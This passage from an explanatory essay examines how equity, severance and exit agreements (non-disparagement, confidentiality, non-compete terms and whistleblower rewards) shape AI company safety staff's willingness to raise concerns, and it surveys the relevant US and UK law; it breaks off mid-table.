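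Legal protection didn't seem to help much. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened job protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies, but the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. The drop is weak evidence that the law failed, because other rules changed at the same time and the data end two years after it passed. "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" gives a plausible reason why the effect might be weak. A law can protect someone's current job but not their promotion prospects or friendships at work, and the job may disappear anyway if the fraud bankrupts the company.

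A larger study gives a less alarming picture of what happens to whistleblowers. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tracked as many as 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. In their lawsuits, over a third said their employer had fired them, and 21% described no retaliation. People suing an employer have reason to stress bad treatment, so these figures may overstate retaliation.

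Whistleblowers' later careers were often fine. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, found that the average whistleblower had a new job within about a year. That job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, and another 21% became self-employed. These outcomes were better than the lawyer of James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, expected for his client, who he predicted would never work in corporate America again. The study's career data cover 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, and people whose careers have collapsed are less likely to keep a profile up to date.

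Dey and colleagues estimated lost income by comparing the whistleblowers with similar people in similar jobs at the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower over the next ten years, or up to $6,500 a year. Nearly all of the loss fell on ordinary staff rather than managers. The true loss could be considerably larger, because the estimate uses the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

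The expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of the estimated loss. That is an average, and individual rewards depend heavily on luck, since many suits recover nothing.

### Do rewards bring in more reports, or just worse ones?

Dey and colleagues also tested whether larger rewards produce more reports, using over 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012. Three US appeals court decisions had made these suits more lucrative in some parts of the country but not others. Panels of randomly chosen judges made the decisions, so the change was close to a natural experiment. The affected courts then received 6.9% more suits than they otherwise would have.

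The additional suits were not weak on average, contrary to what critics of rewards expect. The Justice Department investigated suits in the affected courts for 36.5% longer, which suggests it found more in them worth pursuing. It also joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. Employees were no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first. Dyck and colleagues likewise found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care than elsewhere.

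In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but also to claims without merit. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, so the protection deterred less misconduct than it might have. The field studies probably deserve more weight on the question of meritless claims. A False Claims Act suit takes years and usually needs a lawyer, who has little reason to accept a hopeless case. An AI reporting office that accepted anonymous tips through a web form wouldn't have that filter. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, according to Beri and Baker.

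Very large rewards could also make colleagues wary of each other. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, an account of research by the accounting scholar Zheng, explains that reporting falls once rewards are too high because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report wrongdoing. This would be a serious problem at an AI company, where safety researchers depend on engineers to tell them when a test goes badly. Engineers may do so less often if the researcher could earn millions by reporting it.

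Another worry is that payment weakens moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of duty may be less willing if colleagues will assume they did it for the money. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards generally increase reporting in experiments but that results conflict on whether they weaken moral motives. They also cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act. These whistleblowers stood to gain a lot of money but named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People like to describe themselves that way, so the study shows only that moral motives and rewards can coexist.

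A reward can make outsiders doubt a whistleblower's motives even if it doesn't change them. In the earlier example about Jacob Coxon, a listener could be about 91% confident that a researcher who gave up a large grant to speak was sincere. If a reward doubled the number of sincere warnings from 100 to 200 but raised the number of exaggerated ones from 10 to 50, the listener could be only 80% confident that any given warning was sincere. This would matter much less to a regulator that can demand documents than to a newspaper reader who has only the researcher's word.

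### How much of this carries over to AI safety staff?

Most of this research concerns wrongdoing that someone could prove. A safety inspector, for example, can see that a machine has no guard. In Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing was usually still going on, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood its general nature and scope. But Coxon was warning about the future, as many safety researchers do. They worry about what a more capable model might do, but they can't be sure, and the company may be acting lawfully.

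Reward programmes offer very little to employees who raise concerns about lawful decisions, because the rewards are a share of the penalty and a lawful decision leads to no penalty. Income protection could still help these employees, since it doesn't depend on proving anything. So the research on unemployment benefits probably applies to a wider range of AI safety concerns than the research on rewards does.

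Some AI safety concerns resemble ordinary fraud. If a company told investors or a government that it had run a safety test when it hadn't, an employee could prove it with a few documents, and the evidence on rewards would apply fairly well. The problem would be the size of the reward. If a programme paid 20% of any fine and the hypothetical researcher had a one-in-four chance of collecting, the fine would have to reach $50 million before the expected reward covered the $2.5 million of lost equity. The average expected reward under the False Claims Act is $140,000, less than two months of this researcher's vesting.

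Beri and Baker recognise this problem and suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive a larger share than the 10% to 30% that US financial regulators pay, unless the fines are very high. They also think rewards should always be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the profit.

AI researchers may find another job more easily than most whistleblowers because their skills are scarce. The managers in Dey and colleagues' study, who presumably also had good prospects, suffered little lasting loss of income. But the study's measure, which is based on neighbourhood incomes, would hardly reflect the loss of a $2.5 million share grant. None of these studies measures what happens when most of an employee's pay is unvested equity in a company whose value is rising quickly.

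The option research is mainly about staff who fear a fall in the share price, so it doesn't fill that gap. Anthropic's older options cost about $3 to exercise, so a 20% fall from $83 would reduce their paper gain by about 21%, nearly the same as for ordinary shares. On the invented researcher's whole $4 million grant, a 20% fall would cost $800,000, less than a third of the cost of dismissal. And a warning about future risks may not move the price at all. Most safety staff probably fear losing their job and its unvested shares more than they fear hurting the share price.

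Employees also stay silent for reasons that money can't fix. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that employees often don't know that regulators' whistleblower programmes exist, or aren't sure that the regulator would investigate. A researcher who thinks no official would understand a report about a model's hidden reasoning has little reason to send one, even if their income is safe.

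If employees don't report wrongdoing because they would lose income, the usual severance offer replaces little of it. US unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of an ordinary worker's pay for up to 26 weeks, up to a weekly cap. Replacing half of the hypothetical researcher's salary and vesting for 26 weeks would take about $325,000. Severance of three months' salary would be $75,000, less than a quarter of that amount.

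## Should safety staff be paid in cash, or have their pay capped?

Severance helps people only after they have lost their jobs. A company could also change how it pays safety staff while they work there, so that they have less to lose by calling a model dangerous. One proposal is to pay them in cash instead of equity. Another is to cap their pay, which can mean several things.

### The argument for cash

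In September 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued that AI companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to build and release.
2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building or releasing models.
3. So the people whose job is to sound the alarm could lose a great deal of money by doing it.
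4. Cash pay would remove this conflict of interest.

He concluded that companies should switch these people to cash. Evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous, so even an honest evaluator with a lot of money at stake may decide that a worrying test result needs one more check, or that it falls just short of the threshold for a delay.

Suppose an evaluator holds $5 million in equity and recommends delaying a release. If the delay cuts the company's share price by 10%, the evaluator loses $500,000, while a colleague paid entirely in cash loses nothing. Even if the recommendation raises the chance of a delay by only 20 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss is $100,000, a third of a $300,000 salary.

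The weakest step is the claim that stopping a release lowers the share price. If the model would have caused a scandal, a delay might protect the share price, so equity gives evaluators some reason to be careful. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, while a dangerous model could do far more damage than that to other people. Equity therefore encourages too little caution about the risks that matter most to the public.

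### How people who hold equity see it

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that a salary or equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He added in a footnote that someone with influence over an AI company's safety decisions can affect the value of its equity much more directly than an outside investor can.

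Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would go far towards removing it. He still accepted the equity for the time being, partly because he might donate some of the money, and partly for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He said he might give it up later, as he learned more about his role.

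His financial plan should make it easier for him to resign. It does less to reduce the bias in his judgement, because someone who could live comfortably without $5 million may still very much want to keep it.

An Anthropic employee replied that their equity had only a tiny effect on their judgement. They couldn't recall thinking about it when they argued internally for something commercially costly, and they thought their social circle and their stable, high-status job biased them much more. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, so introspection can't settle the question. But the employee is probably right that social pressure matters a lot, and paying evaluators in cash wouldn't change their social circle.

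### Does giving the money away solve the problem?

Some Anthropic staff plan to donate much of their equity. According to one comment on Carlsmith's post, the company matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one on up to a quarter.

Donating can make the conflict larger. Suppose the evaluator with $5 million pledges half of it and gets the three-to-one match. Charities then stand to receive $10 million, with $2.5 million from the evaluator and $7.5 million from Anthropic. If the match is also in shares, a 10% fall costs the evaluator $250,000 and the charities $1 million. An evaluator who cares as much about the charities' money as about their own now stands to lose $1.25 million from that fall, compared with $500,000 before the pledge.

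The employee who played down the effect of equity accepted that shares pledged to charity are a source of bias. But they said refusing their own equity would barely reduce that bias, because colleagues with much larger holdings planned to support similar causes. Cash pay removes such employees' personal financial stake in the company, but most of their charitable interest in its success remains.

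The same problem affects some outside evaluators. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of AI safety funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. So an evaluator who owns no shares may still work for an organisation whose future grants depend on AI share prices.

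### What cash would cost

One critic of Scholl's proposal estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 employees would cost about $600 million a year. But Scholl proposed the switch only for risk evaluators, who are a small minority of staff. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so replacing it with cash for 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year, or about 2.5% of the company's total stock-based pay.

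A harder problem is that staff paid in cash would miss any rise in the share price. The hypothetical employee who joined Anthropic in March 2025 with $1 million of RSUs had a grant worth $14.8 million at the listing price. A colleague who had agreed to $1 million in cash over the same four years would still get $1 million. Carlsmith worried that paying safety staff much less than other staff would make safety jobs less attractive to strong researchers who care about both safety and money.

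The company could raise evaluators' cash pay whenever its shares rose, but then evaluators would again profit from a higher share price. It would do better to agree a fixed premium in advance, for example $1.5 million in cash instead of $1 million in shares. Nobody can know beforehand what premium is fair. Shares can also turn out to be worth less than the cash alternative. By late November 2026, for example, someone who had received Anthropic RSUs at $83 would have been better off with cash.

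### What cash would leave unchanged

Staff paid in cash would still be afraid of losing their jobs. If the company replaced the hypothetical researcher's equity with $83,333 a month in cash and dismissed them after 18 months, they would lose $2.5 million in future pay.

Cash would still remove the cliff, prevent a rising share price from increasing the loss, and let the researcher use money already earned without waiting for a tender offer. If the company kept the same formula, severance of three months' salary would also rise from $75,000 to $325,000.

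Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't change the incentives of executives, who usually make the final decision and hold far more equity. A 10% fall in the share price would cost an executive with $500 million in shares $50 million. In April 2024, Scholl raised a similar concern with Holden Karnofsky, who was moving from Open Philanthropy to a policy think tank and is married to Anthropic's president. Scholl suggested that Karnofsky might be among the people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife wasn't then planning to sell all of her equity.

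A company can't easily switch its founders to cash, because they got their shares by starting it, but it can keep people with large holdings from voting on some decisions. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its non-profit board in 2019. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the organisation's mission. A company could apply the same rule to votes on disputed releases.

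Some people think evaluators should hold as much equity as their colleagues. An alarm is more convincing if it costs the person who raises it, as with Jacob Coxon's resignation. This could well work inside a company, where colleagues may be more willing to accept bad news from someone who loses money along with them.

Criticism that goes against the critic's own financial interest is less convincing to the public, who often can't tell what is in a company's interest. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares after leaving Anthropic, and they counted against him even though his criticism of OpenAI went against his financial interest. In late 2026 the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether keeping the shares undermined his credibility. Coxon answered, "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, and agreed that it was "blood money".

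Even inside the company, making evaluators bear a cost for raising the alarm probably does more harm than good. The cost makes a warning more convincing, but that is of little use if it stops evaluators from giving one.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

Capping pay could also reduce what staff stand to lose, but people use the word "cap" for quite different rules.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
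|---|---|---|
| Cap on total pay | Everything the employer pays someone in a year | No researcher gets more than $1 million a year |
| Cap on equity's upside | The most that a grant can ever pay out | A $500,000 grant can never pay more than $5 million |
| Limit on sales | How much equity someone can turn into cash at one time | Nobody sells more than $30 million in one tender offer |
| Cap on severance | The payment when someone leaves | No more than three months' salary |

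A cap on total pay reduces the conflict only if the company cuts equity to meet it. If only one company capped pay, it would lose staff to its rivals. If several companies agreed on a cap, they would probably break US competition law, which forbids employers from fixing wages together.

A limit on sales makes the conflict worse, because people have to keep shares they would rather sell. OpenAI tripled its limit to $30 million per person for the October 2025 sale, and about 75 people sold the maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Their sales came to about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. Selling made them less dependent on OpenAI's future value, so a higher limit can make staff more independent even though it gives them more cash. Recent hires benefited least, because sellers had to have held their shares for at least two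 years.

A cap on severance makes it harder for staff to leave and does not reduce their financial stake in the share price. Britain capped severance for public-sector workers at £95,000 from late 2020 to early 2021. Severance caps are separate from tax limits on payments after a takeover and from legal caps on court awards.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI used to cap returns on its equity. When it created its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit, and that anything above it would go to the controlling non-profit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

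OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that Altman said in 2021 that the multiple had fallen to single digits. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged that plan.

The 2019 announcement covered employees but didn't give the multiple at which their returns were capped. Outside guides to OpenAI's pay later put the cap at ten times the starting value of the profit units, so units worth $2 million in a job offer could pay out at most $20 million. OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed the figure publicly.

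A cap like this makes a holder impartial only once the equity's uncapped value is well above the cap. A $500,000 grant with a tenfold cap, for example, can never pay more than $5 million. If the units would be worth $8 million without the cap, a 10% fall lowers that to $7.2 million, and the holder still gets $5 million. If they would be worth exactly $5 million, the same fall cuts the holder's payout to $4.5 million. A 10% fall costs the holder nothing only if the uncapped value starts above about $5.6 million.

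Many OpenAI staff would not have reached a tenfold cap. The company's value rose about sixfold between mid-2024 and October 2025, so units granted in mid-2024 would have fallen short. Earlier employees may have reached the cap, and they would then have had no financial reason to keep their units. Critics of the cap thought this would make staff think only about the short term, but it would also have made it easier for a worried researcher to sell and leave.

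In a May 2025 letter to staff, Altman said that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (OpenAI, 2025). He said the capped structure had made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the change would remove the profit cap.

OpenAI announced the new structure on 28 October 2025. All holders now own the same type of stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the company in place of its right to everything above the caps. It will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Safety staff who hold stock no longer have a cap on how much they can gain from the company's growth.

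### What banks have tried

Banking is the best comparison, because regulators have restricted bankers' pay since the 2008 financial crisis. From 2014, European Union law limited bonuses for staff whose decisions could put a bank at serious risk. A bonus could be no larger than the person's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed.

The law capped the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, so banks could keep total pay the same by raising salaries. For example, if a banker had a salary of £200,000 and a bonus of £800,000, the bank could, with shareholders' approval, pay £333,333 in salary and £666,667 in bonus instead, for the same total of £1 million. Many banks did raise fixed pay, some through monthly allowances.

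The United Kingdom removed its version of the cap on 31 October 2023. Its regulators argued that the cap hadn't limited total pay and had left banks with higher fixed costs, which are hard to cut in a bad year. Under the cap, the bank in the example would have to pay the banker £333,333 instead of £200,000, even after heavy losses.

A shift to fixed pay was a drawback for banks, but it is more or less what Scholl wants for AI safety staff. But the effect would be modest. The hypothetical researcher gets $300,000 in salary and $1 million in equity each year. If equity were capped at twice salary, the company could pay $433,333 in salary and $866,667 in equity without changing total pay, and the researcher's equity would fall by only 13%. If equity were capped at the same amount as salary, it would fall by 35%.

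Another European rule is closer to Scholl's proposal. Banks must pay risk and compliance staff according to how well they do their own jobs, independently of the results of the business they oversee. A risk officer shouldn't get a bigger bonus because the trading desk whose trades they check had a profitable year. Regulators also expect these employees' pay to be mostly fixed.

But the rule doesn't stop risk staff from owning shares in the bank. European law generally requires senior risk-takers, including the heads of control departments, to take at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments. This may do little harm at a large bank, because one trading desk has a limited effect on the share price. At an AI company, a single new model can account for much of the company's expected growth, so shares tie an evaluator's wealth closely to the product they are judging. An AI company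 that wanted the same independence would need to bar its evaluators from holding any of its equity.

An employer could still pay safety staff bonuses for good work, for example if their predictions about a model proved accurate after release. Paying them for each problem they found would be a mistake, because it would reward false alarms.

### What each design would do

| Design | Fear of a lower share price | Fear of dismissal | Trouble selling after leaving |
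|---|---|---|---|
| Cash worth as much as the equity | Removed, apart from older shares and charitable hopes | Remains | Removed |
| Cap on equity's upside | Removed only well above the cap | Remains | Remains |
| Cap on total pay | Smaller if the company cuts equity | Smaller, because the job pays less | Remains for any equity |
| Higher limits on sales | Smaller for those who sell | Remains | Smaller if former staff can sell too |
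| Bank-style bonuses for control staff | Remains if they also hold shares | Remains | Remains |

Cash looks like the best of these for the small group who assess whether a model is safe to release. It deals directly with the conflict of interest, and a large AI company can afford it. The case is weaker for the rest of the safety staff. A researcher who studies how models reason, for example, has less say over a release. Switching everyone to cash would also cost more and might drive good people into other jobs.

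A company that made the switch would also have to deal with shares its evaluators already hold. An engineer who moves to the evaluation team could bring several million dollars of equity, and at Anthropic the lock-up might prevent them from selling most of it until spring 2027. The company could exchange the engineer's unvested units for cash at the price on the day of the transfer, and keep the engineer off the most important release decisions until they have sold the rest.

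## Which exit terms can a company enforce?

A company that pays its safety researchers in cash can still ask them to stay silent when they leave. How much of that silence it can enforce depends largely on state law. California law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

Suppose the hypothetical researcher leaves after 18 months, and the company offers $75,000 in severance for signing a typical agreement. The agreement requires the researcher to release all claims, keep the company's information confidential, never disparage it, repay part of a signing bonus and not work for competitors for a year. The offer expires in a week. A California court would probably enforce the release almost as written and refuse to enforce the ban on working for competitors. The other terms fall between these two in enforceability.

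### The release and the deadline for signing

Courts generally enforce a release of claims if the employee signed voluntarily and got something the employer didn't already owe. The release can cover a claim that the dismissal was retaliation. Suppose a researcher is offered $75,000 to sign and has a one-in-five chance of winning $1 million for unlawful dismissal. Signing would give up a claim worth about $200,000 in exchange for the $75,000.

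In California, a general release doesn't by default cover claims the employee doesn't know about when signing. Most agreements ask the employee to waive this protection, so a researcher who later finds evidence of retaliation usually can't sue over it. But a release can't cover what the company does after the employee signs, or take away unemployment benefits.

California requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consider an agreement and to tell them they may consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline in 2024 would usually have met this minimum, because seven days normally include five business days. Federal law gives more time to people aged 40 or over, though many AI researchers are younger than that. An employer that wants people in this age group to release age-discrimination claims must give them 21 days to decide, or 45 in a group layoff, and another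 seven to change their minds.

California bars companies from withholding wages until an employee signs a release. That ban may not cover vested equity, because the law is less settled on whether equity counts as wages. An employee can't dismiss a threat to cancel equity as easily as a threat to withhold earned salary.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Courts generally enforce confidentiality agreements too, and these can cover much more than trade secrets. A trade secret, such as a training method, is information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. Internal advice against releasing a model might not qualify, since a competitor could do little with it, but a contract can still make it confidential.

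Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people disclose trade secrets to government officials or to a lawyer without liability. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the person must make the disclosure in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

This immunity covers trade-secret claims but doesn't expressly cover breach of contract, so a company could still sue over the confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but they consider how much the person took. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a breach-of-contract claim against Mary Cafasso, a General Dynamics employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of company data while preparing to report suspected fraud. A researcher who gives an official one relevant memo is in a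 much stronger position than one who copies a whole shared drive.

California's main whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. It also bars company policies that would prevent such reports. The Institute for Law & AI considers it the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, but notes that it doesn't protect reports of serious dangers that break no law. California's newer AI safety law, SB 53, covers reports of some of those dangers and, as Gantt notes, applies to contracts as well as policies. A proposed federal bill would go further.

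### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A separate federal rule, Rule 21F-17, prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible violation of securities law. The official text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, expressly lists threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement among the prohibited actions. A company can therefore break the rule with a warning letter, even if it never sues. The rule exempts some information covered by a lawyer's duty to a client.

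The SEC has also applied the rule to severance agreements that allow reports but remove the reward for making them. On 22 May 2026 it settled a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. About 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them contact agencies, including the SEC, but made them give up any money that resulted. Foot Locker used these terms from at least July 2020 to June 2024, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 release also allowed contact with agencies but limited what a former employee could collect.

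The SEC treated a clause in Foot Locker's severance agreements as a violation because employees had to forgo possible whistleblower rewards to get their severance. The SEC knew of nobody the clause had deterred and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it, and the company had begun removing it before SEC staff made contact. Foot Locker paid a $148,000 penalty, about $1,000 for each person who had signed, without admitting the findings.

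The rule also covers private companies such as OpenAI, whose shares don't yet trade on an exchange. The SEC (2023) fined the privately held energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 over similar terms. Monolith had told former employees that their agreements didn't limit their right to a reward, and the SEC took this into account when it set the penalty.

Every SEC case of this kind has ended in a settlement, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), so no judge has decided whether giving up a reward impedes reporting. There may also be fewer cases in future. The law firm Debevoise, quoted by Ervine (2026) in *SEC Enforcement*, expects the current commission to pursue mainly wording that clearly breaks the rule. A fine of this size would hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although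 the bad publicity might.

### Promises not to criticise the company

In much of the United States, a company can pay a departing employee to promise never to criticise it, and can enforce that promise. In California, however, separation agreements since 2022 may not stop an employee from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace, and a non-disparagement clause must include a statement to that effect. The law is best known for protecting people who report harassment, but it also covers other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful.

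The California rule can protect someone who talks to a journalist, because it isn't limited to reports to officials. Employers may still protect confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the release of a dangerous model as an act "in the workplace", even if the release broke a law.

A second limit comes from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions. In February 2023 it ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered furloughed employees severance agreements barring them from disparaging the hospital or disclosing the agreements' terms. According to the NLRB's *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements Requiring Employees to*, the Board held that merely offering an agreement that requires employees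 to broadly give up their labour rights is unlawful, even if the employee never signs it.

The decision applies whether or not staff have a union, but it excludes managers and supervisors, according to Proskauer's *Drafter Beware* (2023). The law firm Bracewell says the Board interprets "supervisor" strictly, so an impressive job title isn't enough to make someone a supervisor. Most researchers are probably covered, then. A team leader who can hire or discipline people probably isn't, and someone who sets the company's release policy might count as a manager.

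Even for covered staff, the decision protects speech about working conditions much more than speech about AI risk. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but didn't mention their pay dispute with it. A researcher who said "the company punished people who asked for a delay" would therefore have a better claim to protection than one who said "the company's model is dangerous".

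According to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026), the Board has indicated that employers may also still be able to use narrower clauses that keep trade secrets and settlement amounts confidential or forbid defamatory statements.

McLaren Macomb was still binding in late November 2026, but it may not last much longer. In 2024, a federal appeals court enforced the Board's order against the hospital without deciding whether the new standard was right. The Board applied the standard again in April 2026, against Prime Communications. Its two Republican members said they were open to reconsidering the standard, but they lacked the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent.

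Republicans gained a third member on the Board in August, when James Macy joined (National Law Review, *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery*, 2026). Nine days later Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel and in effect its chief prosecutor, confirmed that she had asked the Board to overrule McLaren Macomb (*Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, 2026). She made the request in a case about Valley Radiology. A judge had found in March that Valley Radiology offered an employee an unlawfully broad agreement (CDF Labor Law, *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now*, 2026).

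The new majority has already moved against other precedents. In September it restored an employer-friendly standard on misconduct during union activity, although it said it was following a court ruling. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), published on 19 November, still lists McLaren Macomb among the decisions at risk.

Carey told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. However, she can decline to prosecute a case, and nobody can appeal her refusal. An employee can't enforce this part of labour law alone, so the protection may already be weaker in practice than it looks. If the Board overrules the decision, the California and SEC rules will remain.

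### Repaying a bonus

California's AB 692 limits when a company can reclaim a bonus from someone who leaves soon after receiving it. For contracts signed on or after 1 January 2026, the law generally forbids terms that make workers pay their employer, or take on a debt, because their job has ended.

Signing bonuses are an exception if the employer meets several conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement, and the worker has at least five business days to consult a lawyer about it.
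- The worker can choose to receive the bonus at the end of the retention period instead, with no risk of having to repay it.
- The retention period is no longer than two years, and the amount owed falls in proportion to the time served, without interest.
- The worker resigned, or the employer dismissed them for misconduct.

If the hypothetical researcher received a $200,000 signing bonus with a two-year retention period and resigned after 18 months, the company could reclaim a quarter of it, or $50,000. It could reclaim nothing if it dismissed the researcher without alleging misconduct. If it found misconduct, the researcher would therefore lose $50,000 in addition to any severance.

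The exception covers only payments made at the start of a job. A company that gives an existing employee a retention bonus would now probably have to pay it at the end of the period, rather than pay it early and demand it back. A worker can sue over an unlawful term for their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, and can recover legal fees.

AB 692 probably doesn't protect unvested shares, because losing them isn't a repayment. In 2009 the California Supreme Court ruled against a former Citigroup employee who had chosen to take part of his pay in restricted stock and resigned before it vested. He hadn't met the condition for earning the stock, so the company didn't owe it to him. Taking back vested shares would be easier to challenge.

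### Joining a competitor

California has long refused to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, except in a few situations such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has also barred employers from including such a term in an employment contract or trying to enforce one, even if the employee signed it in another state. The employee can sue for damages and legal fees.

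Employers can't easily avoid the ban by threatening someone's benefits instead. In 1965 the California Supreme Court refused to let a company end a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. But in Delaware, where many companies register, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company could enforce a term requiring a former manager to return gains from his shares if he joined a rival. A researcher who lives and works in California can usually insist on California law in an employment dispute, but may first have to argue about which state's law governs the share plan.

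British employers can delay an employee's move to a competitor in two ways. One is a long notice period, often called garden leave, in which the employee is paid but doesn't work. The other is a non-compete period after the job ends, which may be unpaid. Courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information.

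Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete clauses for some AI staff in Britain. The clauses typically lasted six months, or up to a year for some senior researchers. The company paid some staff not to work during this time. Google said it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts matched market standards.

Suppose a London researcher earning £20,000 a month has six months' paid notice, followed by a six-month ban on working for competitors. The researcher receives £120,000 during the notice period, which is more generous than most American severance, but generally can't start another job without permission, even at a safety charity. The ban that follows should allow the charity job but block a move to OpenAI. A California researcher could start at the charity or OpenAI the day after resigning, but the former employer would owe no pay after the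 last day.

Garden leave also delays criticism, because the researcher is still an employee with a duty of loyalty. Criticizing the company could lead to dismissal and the loss of the remaining pay. British whistleblower law still protects some reports during this period, but not a general warning that AI companies are moving too fast.

### One disclosure, three listeners

The hypothetical researcher, who supervised nobody, signed the agreement in California. They now want to reveal that the company released a model in March although its own evaluation team had advised it to wait. Nobody outside the company knows about this advice.

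Telling a regulator is the safest choice if the researcher suspects that the company broke a law. A company can usually ignore its staff's advice legally. But if it told investors that its evaluators had approved the model, the researcher could report possible securities fraud to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 would bar the company from using the agreement to stop the report. If the release broke California's AI safety law, the researcher could go to the state's attorney general. The trade-secret immunity would apply in both cases, as long as the report was confidential and made only to report a suspected violation of law.

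If the researcher thinks the release was reckless but legal, most of these protections do not apply, because there is no securities violation to report and no suspected crime to trigger the trade-secret immunity. SB 53 may still help if the danger is severe enough. Otherwise the researcher has to hope that a court would refuse, on public policy grounds, to punish someone for warning the government.

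The researcher would take the most risk by speaking to a journalist. Rule 21F-17 and the trade-secret immunity don't cover disclosures to the press, and McLaren Macomb helps only with what the researcher says about working conditions. California's rule on separation agreements would help if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe the release was unlawful and a court accepted that the release was an act in the workplace. If the release was lawful, revealing the advice would probably breach the confidentiality clause, and calling the company reckless would breach the non-disparagement clause.

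An outside safety group such as METR is legally closer to a journalist than to a regulator. It has no official powers, and its agreement with a company doesn't automatically allow former employees to talk to it. If the group keeps what a former researcher tells it private, the company may suffer less harm and have less reason to sue, but the researcher may still have broken the contract.

The trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about a suspected violation of law, so a researcher could explain the facts to a safety group's lawyer before the group's technical staff hear them. The immunity also covers disclosures made "indirectly" to officials, which might include asking the group to pass a report to the government. Relying on that reading would be risky, because the group's staff would see the secret before passing it on.

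| Listener | If the researcher suspects a violation of law | If the release seems lawful |
|---|---|---|
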